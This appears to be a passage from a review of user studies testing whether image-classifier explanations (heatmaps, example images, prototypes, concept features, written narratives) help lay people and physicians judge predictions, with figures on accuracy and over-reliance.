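By this calculation, no group of people beat the classifier alone on dogs. On ImageNet, the rule would score at least 83.8 per cent. People shown only the classifier's confidence scored 84.8 per cent, and those shown the best heatmap scored 88.8. Showing neighbours as well as confidence added about four points to the score for confidence alone. So people who know the objects can improve on the classifier, and explanations seem to add to the gain.

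### Localisation scores against human accuracy

A localisation score that predicted human accuracy would be valuable because object boxes cost less than participants. Nguyen and colleagues compared localisation scores with human accuracy for the 150 correctly classified photographs in each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the linear correlation with human accuracy was 0.22 for overlap with the object's box, 0.21 for the pointing game, and 0.15 for a pass-or-fail version of overlap. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on either dataset, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged a label correctly even when the map missed the object.

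The correlation is weak partly because the measurements are noisy. Only about two people judged each image with each type of map, so an image's measured accuracy was usually 0, 50 or 100 per cent. If the true accuracy for different images varied around the observed average of 89 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points, even a score that predicted it perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measurements. Correcting for this noise would raise the observed correlation from 0.22 to about 0.36, which is still weak. The comparison covered only correct labels, so it did not test whether well-placed maps help people reject wrong ones.

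In *HIVE*, a second research group (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) obtained a similar result with a different task. Three localisation scores for Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the predictions, and no meaningful relationship with people's choices between several predictions. Both groups compared images within a method, so neither result shows whether localisation scores could rank whole methods by how much they help people.

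### Four explanation methods on common tasks

HIVE is a set of tasks for comparing explanations of different forms. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks built to be explainable: BagNet, whose heatmaps add up the evidence from small areas; ProtoPNet; and ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks at each branch whether the image contains a certain prototype. To stop people relying on what they already knew, the researchers used bird species and hid the names of the predicted classes.

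In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was right, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The table gives the results for birds as percentages.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class chosen, network correct | Right class chosen, network wrong |
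|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | not reported |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | not reported |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in errors. But their study had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. In the 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw only a label and its confidence accepted 67 per cent of the labels for natural dog images, although half of the labels were wrong. Explanations changed that figure by −4 to +7 percentage points, and only the control heatmap lowered it. Much of the over-acceptance therefore seems to occur even without explanations.

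Grad-CAM looks poor on the agreement task and excellent on the distinction task. Kim and colleagues also asked users which class the network had predicted, and the answers help to explain the difference. Grad-CAM users were right 69.2 per cent of the time when the prediction was correct and 53.6 per cent when it was wrong. When it was wrong, only 26.4 per cent of their answers identified the true class. A set of four maps apparently shows which class the network favours, which is also the right answer whenever the network is correct. The maps give hardly any indication of whether the network is correct.

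The ranking on the agreement task reversed on ImageNet. With birds, people believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, by 18 percentage points for BagNet and 5 for Grad-CAM. On ImageNet, the gap was 2 points for BagNet and 16 for Grad-CAM. On the distinction task, when the network was right, Grad-CAM scored higher than BagNet on both datasets, but its score fell from 71.2 per cent on birds to 51.2 per cent on ImageNet.

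Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and lowered this to 3.5 after seeing their results.

### Whether matched patches look alike

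A prototype network's explanation helps a viewer only if the matched patches look alike. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate this similarity and compared the ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree, the linear correlation was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, they report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, neither of them significant. A negative value apparently means agreement here. The published significance levels are consistent with samples of only ten points, so the ProtoPNet result does not rule out a moderate relationship. There is better evidence for ProtoTree that the network's scores differ from human judgments of similarity.

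Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised these questions in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, arguing that people use graded ratings inconsistently when the grades are undefined. HIVE also drew a rectangle around each matched area, which can include parts of the bird that the network did not respond to. It grouped the prototypes by class and hid their match scores, whereas a ProtoPNet combines the scores of all its prototypes. It tested only two prototype networks, both on the same dataset.

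Their alternative replaces ratings with choices in three tests. In the first, people see two prototypes from different networks, outlined along the edge of the heatmap, and say which ones mark a relevant and identifying part of the object. In the second, they judge whether a prototype and the area it matches show the same thing. Both tests allow the answers "both" and "none", so the results are not only relative. In the third, people see the ten best-matching prototypes for a photograph, each with a relative match score and a class number, and say which class the network assigned to the photograph. The table gives the percentages of prototypes accepted, matches judged similar and network decisions people predicted correctly, over birds, cars and a small set of ImageNet animals.

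| Network | Clear prototype | Similar match | Decision predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

The second column supports HIVE's finding with better questions and more networks. Even for TesNet, people saw a similarity in fewer than half the matches. For ACE, which groups image patches into concepts but is not a classifier, people saw a similarity between two patches from the same group 31 per cent of the time.

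The high figures in the last column are harder to interpret. If eight of the ten prototypes carry the number 17, a participant can answer "17" without looking at the pictures, and no control group saw only the numbers and scores. Each ProtoPool prototype carried three class numbers, which may explain the method's low result. Davoodi and colleagues also left out photographs where the ten prototypes did not reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool's bird network, the top ten reproduced only 12 per cent of decisions. None of the three tests had participants judge whether the network was right, so the critique improves the evidence on similarity but does not change HIVE's results on wrong predictions.

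### Neighbours with the matching parts marked

A neighbour explanation leaves viewers to work out which part of the picture matters, while a heatmap gives them nothing to compare it with. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) combines the two. Its classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, find the 50 training images most similar to the photograph, reorder them by how well their five best pairs of patches match, and choose the most common class among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five of those images, with boxes around the matching patches. The classifier uses those matches to reorder the images, so the boxes reflect its actual decision.

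The study had 709 lay participants, about 60 for each combination of explanation and dataset. Half of the labels were wrong. In the table, "Hidden boxes" means the same kind of explanation without the patches marked.

| Classifier and explanation | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.6 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary nearest neighbours | 75.8 | 64.8 |
| EMD-Corr | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| EMD-Corr, hidden boxes | 77.7 | 64.1 |
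| CHM-Corr | 77.2 | 69.7 |
| CHM-Corr, hidden boxes | 77.6 | 65.7 |

On ImageNet, the group without explanations did best. This may not contradict the 2021 result, because the earlier study used a single classifier and showed every group the same images. Here each classifier had its own images and its own mistakes, and ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to notice. The comparison with hidden boxes avoids most of this problem. In that comparison, marking the patches significantly improved accuracy on birds, by about four points, but made no significant difference on ImageNet.

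The boxes helped mainly by making people more sceptical. On birds, CHM-Corr users rejected 53 per cent of wrong labels, compared with 41 per cent for people without explanations and 33 per cent for those shown ordinary neighbours. They also accepted slightly fewer correct labels, 86 per cent compared with 90 per cent for people without explanations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that reordering by patches brings in more varied images, and that a box on irrelevant background makes people doubt the label.

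They also estimated the accuracy of a team in which the classifier decides when it is confident and people judge the remaining cases. On ImageNet, the team beat the classifier alone by 2.5 percentage points, whether people saw CHM-Corr's explanations or none. On birds, the gain averaged 0.02 points across four classifiers, although it was 0.8 with CHM-Corr. The better explanation therefore made little difference once the classifier handled the easy cases.

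### Showing the rival classes

If all the neighbours come from the predicted class, a wrong label can look right because the viewer never sees the alternative. For a warbler labelled "goldfinch", the viewer would see only yellow goldfinches as neighbours. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced five neighbours from the top class with one from each of the five most probable classes. It tested both versions on bird photographs with 60 lay people, again with half the labels wrong.

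| Result in per cent | Five from the top class | One from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54.6 | 64.6 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3 | 49.3 |
| Correct labels accepted | 91.0 | 79.8 |

A gain of ten points is large for this field, but it comes at the cost of correct labels. The classifier was right on 88.6 per cent of the full bird test set. If people behaved the same way there, the formula for accuracy would give

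$$0.886\times91.0+0.114\times22.3\approx83.2$$

with neighbours from the top class, and

$$0.886\times79.8+0.114\times49.3\approx76.3$$

with neighbours from five classes. The second explanation would then be seven points worse, and both would be worse than accepting every label. It becomes the better one when the classifier is right less than about 71 per cent of the time. At the real error rate, it would also be worth using if accepting a wrong label did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. This assumes that people would not become more trusting as errors became rarer, which the experiment did not test.

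### Letting people redirect the classifier

Interactive explanations could help people discover why a label is wrong. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look…*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let users of CHM-Corr select which cells of a 7 × 7 grid the classifier should compare, then see its new label and matches. In one example, the classifier labelled a cardinal as a summer tanager when using only the body, and the label changed when a user added the beak. The user still had to accept or reject the original label.

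Eighteen people with machine learning expertise made 1,400 decisions about bird photographs. Their accuracy was 73.6 per cent with the interactive version and 72.7 per cent with the fixed one, not a significant difference. With either version, they rejected only about 60 per cent of wrong labels. The study was small enough that it could have missed a gain of four or five percentage points. The photographs also left little to correct, since most of the birds were already central and clearly visible.

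Users rejected an original wrong label 53 per cent of the time when it stayed the same after the edit, 62 per cent when it changed to another wrong label, and 65 per cent when it changed to the right one. They seem to have treated an unchanged label as confirmation, although a classifier can keep making the same mistake whichever patches it compares.

### Typical examples instead of the nearest ones

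Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, changed how a program chooses the neighbours. When a classifier mislabels an unusual image, its nearest neighbours in the predicted class are often unusual too, which makes the mistake look reasonable. Their method looks for typical members of the class instead. It computes a median image $P_c$ for each class $c$, and uses two attribution methods, LIME and SAGE, to select regions $M^i$ that matter for that class. The three training images $N$ with the lowest

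$$\rho\sum_i\lVert M^i\odot(N-P_c)\rVert^2$$

become the explanation, where $\rho$ is a constant.

The test used handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script chosen because participants would not know it. Each of the 98 people saw 36 digits, half of them mislabelled. Those who saw typical examples judged 70 per cent of the labels correctly, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw ordinary neighbours, and took 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. They agreed less with wrong labels (2.49 against 2.83 on a five-point scale) and about equally with correct ones (4.33 against 4.35). Typical examples therefore improved error-spotting without a measurable loss on correct labels, unlike the neighbours from five classes. Trust, satisfaction and ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly.

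The formula does not contain the image being classified, so every digit with the same predicted label will receive the same three examples unless the program first shortlists similar images. The examples may then show people what a digit usually looks like, which helps them check the label but reveals little about how the classifier reached it. Every group saw neighbours, so the size of the benefit over no explanation is unknown. The method also depends on clean, centred images, because a median of many goldfinch photographs, with birds in different poses and places, would be a blur.

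### Named features that people can correct

A concept bottleneck model first detects named features, such as a striped chest, and then calculates the label from those features alone. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) compared people who received this kind of explanation with unaided people and with people who saw only the model's label. In their image experiment, 342 people sorted photographs of two similar kinds of sparrow, and the model was right on eight of every ten photographs.

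| Support | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 73 |
| Label only | 79 |
| Label and six features | 82 |
| Label and six features that users can change | 83 |

Both groups with features did significantly better than unaided people, while the group with only the label did not. But neither feature group did significantly better than the label-only group, and the model alone would have scored 80. When the model was wrong, unaided people classified about 69 per cent of the photographs correctly, going by the rounded averages, while people who could change the features classified 60 per cent correctly. No difference between groups on these photographs was significant.

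Users mostly changed the features that needed changing, altering 33 per cent of wrongly detected features and 5 per cent of correctly detected ones. About a third of the group never changed anything. Without them, the group's accuracy rose to 86 per cent, just significantly above that of the label-only group ($p=0.049$). The people who used the controls may have been more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding inactive users from a parallel experiment on fraudulent emails brought no similar improvement. But the emails also differed in other ways, such as having features that were more open to interpretation, so the comparison is inconclusive. The researchers had also excluded 209 of the 551 participants in the sparrow experiment for failing attention checks or leaving the browser tab too often.

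### Adding a written explanation to a heatmap

Language models can now describe what a heatmap shows. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added such descriptions to the output of five explanation methods in seven decision scenarios. With the descriptions, the 128 participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust 0.26 points higher. The gain was largest for people with the least experience of such explanations, who may also be the least able to notice when a fluent description is wrong.

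In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) had participants classify dog breeds with either Grad-CAM maps alone or the maps and a narrative written by GPT-4o. The narratives raised people's confidence, especially when the classifier was right, but did not improve their overall accuracy. They also made people more likely to accept the classifier's wrong predictions. Doctors may be affected too, since DHInsights (2026) describes a study of skin-lesion images with both physicians and lay people in which explanations seemed to do more harm than good in some situations.

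## Checking user results with specialists and in working tasks

Most studies of explanations recruit lay people, who lose little by accepting a wrong label. Specialists already know the domain, so they may learn less from an explanation and may notice when it is wrong. They also have limited time, and some of their mistakes do more harm than others. If a doctor accepts a wrong "no tumour" label, the patient may die, whereas overruling a correct one may only lead to an unnecessary scan.

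Suppose an explanation changes people's accuracy by $\Delta_+$ when the classifier's advice is right and by $\Delta_-$ when it is wrong, and that a mistake costs $c_+$ in the first situation and $c_-$ in the other. If a share $\pi$ of the advice is right, the average benefit is

$$\pi\,\Delta_+\,c_+ + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_-\,c_-$$

minus the cost of any extra time. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing has a positive $\Delta_+$ and a negative $\Delta_-$. It can therefore help users of an accurate classifier and harm users of a poor one.

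### Heatmaps, text or both for chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each of 80 X-rays, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants judged whether it was present. They saw 20 suggestions without an explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers chose the cases so that 70 per cent of the suggestions were right.

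Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, however, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They still preferred text. On average they ranked it first and maps last, below no explanation, and they judged the system with maps to be 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. Written narratives had also made people accept more wrong predictions about dog breeds, and medical training evidently does not remove this effect.

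Three radiologists also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation can be correct without being faithful to the network, since a sentence about a real shadow on the lung is correct even if the network ignored the shadow. Correct explanations made wrong suggestions more convincing, and poor explanations made right suggestions less convincing. In these mismatched cases, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. In matched cases, the map and text together raised accuracy significantly, though the reported gain is 4.3 points in one passage of the paper and 6.3 in another.

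A hospital could not get this gain by showing only the matched explanations, because it would need to know which suggestions were wrong. Kayser and colleagues also chose cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality, so the proportions of matches and mismatches may differ in practice. Participants also took longer when they had explanations, spending 36 seconds on an X-ray without one, 40 with a map and 43 with both.

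### Marking the image or showing a typical case

Another chest X-ray experiment, with 220 physicians in the United States, compared two kinds of explanation, one resembling attribution maps and the other resembling example-based explanations. There were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight cases with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the system had found it similar to the patient's X-ray.

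| Result | Boxes | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice, per cent | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Accuracy with wrong advice, per cent | 23.6 | 26.1 |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes saved time and significantly improved accuracy when the advice was right. More than half of the gain in accuracy came from two cases, a hiatus hernia (97 per cent against 80) and a rib fracture (64 against 46). A box shows a physician where to look for a fracture that is easy to miss, and another patient's X-ray cannot do that. Nearest neighbours had done better than Grad-CAM among lay people judging ImageNet labels. The object in an ImageNet photograph is usually easy to find and the difficulty is in naming it, so a comparison picture is more useful there.

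When the advice was wrong, the difference of 2.5 points had a standard error of about four, so the experiment could not show whether boxes led to more mistakes. This uncertainty matters when some mistakes do more harm than others. With 75 per cent of the advice right, as in the experiment, boxes are worthwhile by the formula above unless a mistake after wrong advice is more than nine times as harmful as one after right advice. If boxes actually increased mistakes after wrong advice by 11 points, which is barely consistent with the data, they would stop being worthwhile at a ratio of about two. Physicians also accepted both right and wrong advice faster when they saw boxes, which suggests that they checked it less.

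Radiologists wrote the advice, drew the boxes and chose the typical cases, so the experiment shows what a well-placed map might achieve. A Grad-CAM map that misses the fracture would not help in that way. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations help more than advice alone. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared marked with unmarked X-rays and found that physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited from the marks. All its advice was correct, so it measured only $\Delta_+$.

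### Similar images that support or contradict a label

Bird identification allows tests with specialists who are easier to recruit than radiologists. For *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues recruited 136 people, many through birding and conservation groups, and used a test to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Participants named a bird, saw the classifier's label with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The explanation was either a written description or the three most similar example images, shown without species names.

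Each person saw 12 birds. The label was right for six of them, and in each half the explanation fitted the label three times and conflicted with it three times. Conflicting examples included at least two birds of species other than the one on the label. The researchers measured how often people rightly changed their minds and how often they rightly did not:

$$\text{AI reliance}=\frac{\#\{\text{wrong at first, advice right, right at the end}\}}{\#\{\text{wrong at first, advice right}\}}$$

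$$\text{self-reliance}=\frac{\#\{\text{right at first, advice wrong, right at the end}\}}{\#\{\text{right at first, advice wrong}\}}$$

Experts who had correctly identified a bird abandoned their answer about 70 per cent of the time when three consistent example images supported a wrong label (self-reliance of 0.29). When the images conflicted with the wrong label, self-reliance was 0.57. Written descriptions did not have this effect. Lay people had also rejected fewer wrong labels when all the neighbours came from the predicted class.

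Spitzer and colleagues call the conflicting examples incorrect explanations, but some of them were informative. In one case, the classifier labelled a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, and all three example images showed Tennessee warblers. Hiding such images to make the explanations look consistent would remove a useful warning. The fitting and conflicting explanations came with different photographs, so some of the difference in self-reliance may be due to the birds shown.

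The experts' accuracy rose by about nine points after they saw the advice, to between 55 and 57 per cent. The classifier alone scored 50 per cent. Non-experts' accuracy rose from under 10 per cent to between 43 and 46, so they would have done better by accepting every label. Nobody received labels without explanations, so these gains may be due entirely to the labels.

### What radiologists say and what they change

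Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, observed ten experienced radiologists as each staged three lung cancers in a realistic task. PET-CT combines a scan of the body's metabolic activity with one of its anatomy, and staging records how far a cancer has spread. The radiologists could revise each stage after seeing a recommendation and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was a heatmap for one patient, a plot of higher-level features for another and a decision tree for the third. A radiologist had prepared all the recommendations and explanations, and one recommendation was deliberately altered for each participant.

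The radiologists were more willing to adopt a system with any of the three explanations than one without. On a scale where 3 meant no difference, the median was 5 for heatmaps, 4.5 for feature plots and 4 for decision trees. Yet in about 30 stagings, only one radiologist changed a stage after an explanation. The study also reports that the explanations were significantly useful, but it compared the ratings with 1, the lowest point on the scale, so no rating could have counted against usefulness.

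This design can show what specialists look for in an explanation and how they describe its problems, but not whether explanations make staging more accurate, because there was no separate group without explanations and each radiologist saw only three patients. Radiologists also always saw the explanation after the recommendation, when they had already had a chance to reconsider. The ten participants are co-authors of the paper, so their stated willingness to adopt the system is weaker evidence than their staging decisions.

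Other clinical studies also give reasons not to use trust as a substitute for performance. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) found higher trust in four of seven imaging studies. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that a system with feature-based explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, although they trusted it less than a conventional symptom score (4.62 against 4.95). *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found a rank correlation of only 0.087 between specialists' trust and how closely the explanations matched their own reasoning.

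### Choosing a network and matching hotel rooms

Developers could use attribution maps to decide which network to deploy. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with machine-learning experience two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learned the task, while the other had learned from mislabelled pictures and detected cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples and then judged which network would do better in various situations and on individual photographs. In another task, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a network's answer.

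The researchers also drew "oracle" maps, whose simple artificial patterns revealed the right answer, to see how much any map could help. Some groups saw maps only while studying the examples, and others saw them throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Map | Choosing, examples only | Choosing, throughout | Blur, examples only | Blur, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
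| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 58.3 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 75.6 | 54.2 | 68.1 |

No difference from the group without maps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is only weak evidence that maps are useless to developers, because the published margins of error for choosing a network are consistent with groups of only five to seven people, and even a 19-point difference was not significant. SmoothGrad scored 12 points above the baseline in one condition and 19 below it in the other, which shows how unstable results from such small groups can be.

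In the blur task, the network never changed a negative answer. Participants' descriptions showed that 83 per cent of the people without maps noticed this rule, compared with 13 per cent of those who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. People who had maps throughout often described reading each map separately instead of looking for patterns across the pictures. Heatmaps also changed what participants noticed in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues. Technical experience may not prevent this distraction.

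Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, studied a search engine that investigators use to identify hotel rooms in photographs linked to human trafficking. The engine ranks pictures by their similarity to the photograph, and a heatmap can show which regions made a pair similar. The task was realistic, but the 54 participants came from a college campus and were not investigators.

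Participants scored 1 if they ranked the correct hotel first, ½ if second, and so on, or 0 if they left it out. On the two hard photographs, people with access to heatmaps averaged 0.69 and people without them averaged 0.63. Neither this difference nor those in time and confidence were significant. A rough margin of error for the 0.06 difference runs from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.2, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit.

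Wazzan and colleagues excluded eight of the 27 people who could open heatmaps from their analysis, seven because they never opened one and one because they had not submitted results for most of the tasks. The remaining 19 had all chosen to use heatmaps, while the comparison group still included people who would have ignored them, so the two groups were no longer fully comparable. Participants who understood image search better were more accurate and opened heatmaps about half as often. Among these more knowledgeable participants, those with heatmaps were less confident than those without, although they did no worse.

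### What the pooled evidence adds

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps. Of the 47 that included a condition without explanations, 26 found that explanations helped people, 33 found no effect and 14 found that explanations hindered them. These counts add up to more than 47 because explanations can help with some images and hinder with others in the same study. Only six studies tested domain experts and only six used medical images, so the review mainly covers lay people looking at everyday photographs.

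The results depended on the task. When people had to judge the classifier, for example by predicting its output, maps usually helped only where it was wrong. In tasks that involved judging the image, maps usually helped only where the classifier was right, and the physicians who saw boxes fit this pattern. Results from lay people predicting a network's output are therefore weak evidence of whether its maps will help a doctor reach a diagnosis, even apart from any difference in expertise.

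The journal version, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), concludes that the classifier's accuracy strongly affected the outcome, while features of the explanation had surprisingly little impact. The review mostly covers attribution maps and their variants, so this conclusion does not contradict the differences between text, boxes and typical cases. It suggests that replacing Grad-CAM with another map will usually matter less than whether the prediction is right. The review counts findings without weighting them by size, and only 53 per cent of the studies reported statistical tests, so some of the null results may reflect small samples.

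Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals, 29 of which used images or video. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. All five improvements came from studies that used images: retinal scans, throat photographs and, in three studies, chest X-rays. Both declines also came from image studies, one on recognising skin cancer and one on optometrists' readings of eye scans. At least two of the studies that found no effect used images too, one on grading brain tumours and one on diagnosing hospital patients partly from chest X-rays.

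The five improvements are limited evidence that explanations help. The chest X-ray study gave only correct advice, and the experiment with 220 physicians compared two kinds of explanation without a group that had none. Excluding these two leaves three improvements. Jackson and colleagues also list three studies in which explanations were more likely to lower performance when the advice was wrong, and two of those are among the five improvements. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI systems.

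### Specialists and less experienced users in the same study

A lay study and a clinical one differ in their images, classifier and task as well as their participants, so studies that include both experts and non-experts are more informative. Jackson and colleagues found nine such studies in which AI assistance helped both groups about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more. These counts cover AI assistance with or without explanations. Two studies found that experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts.

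Explanations can affect specialists and non-specialists differently depending on how confident the system appears. In the experiment with 220 physicians, boxes beat typical cases only when the advice was right, and then only at high stated confidence for non-radiologists and at low stated confidence for radiologists. A developer who tested the boxes on emergency doctors would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about when radiologists benefit from them.

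In the bird study, consistent pictures misled experts when the label was wrong, while non-experts' self-reliance hardly changed. This does not show that non-experts were harder to mislead, because they identified fewer than one bird in ten correctly before seeing the advice. All 53 of them together had only about 20 right answers that a wrong label could have made them abandon.

Knowing how classifiers work is also different from knowing the subject of the images. The 11 experts whom Nguyen and colleagues tested on ImageNet knew machine learning, so their similarity to lay users does not show how ornithologists or radiologists would respond. The format of an explanation still affects how accurately radiologists diagnose. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (2026), they were most accurate when a language model explained its advice step by step. They were more likely to follow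 wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, the more familiar format in medicine.
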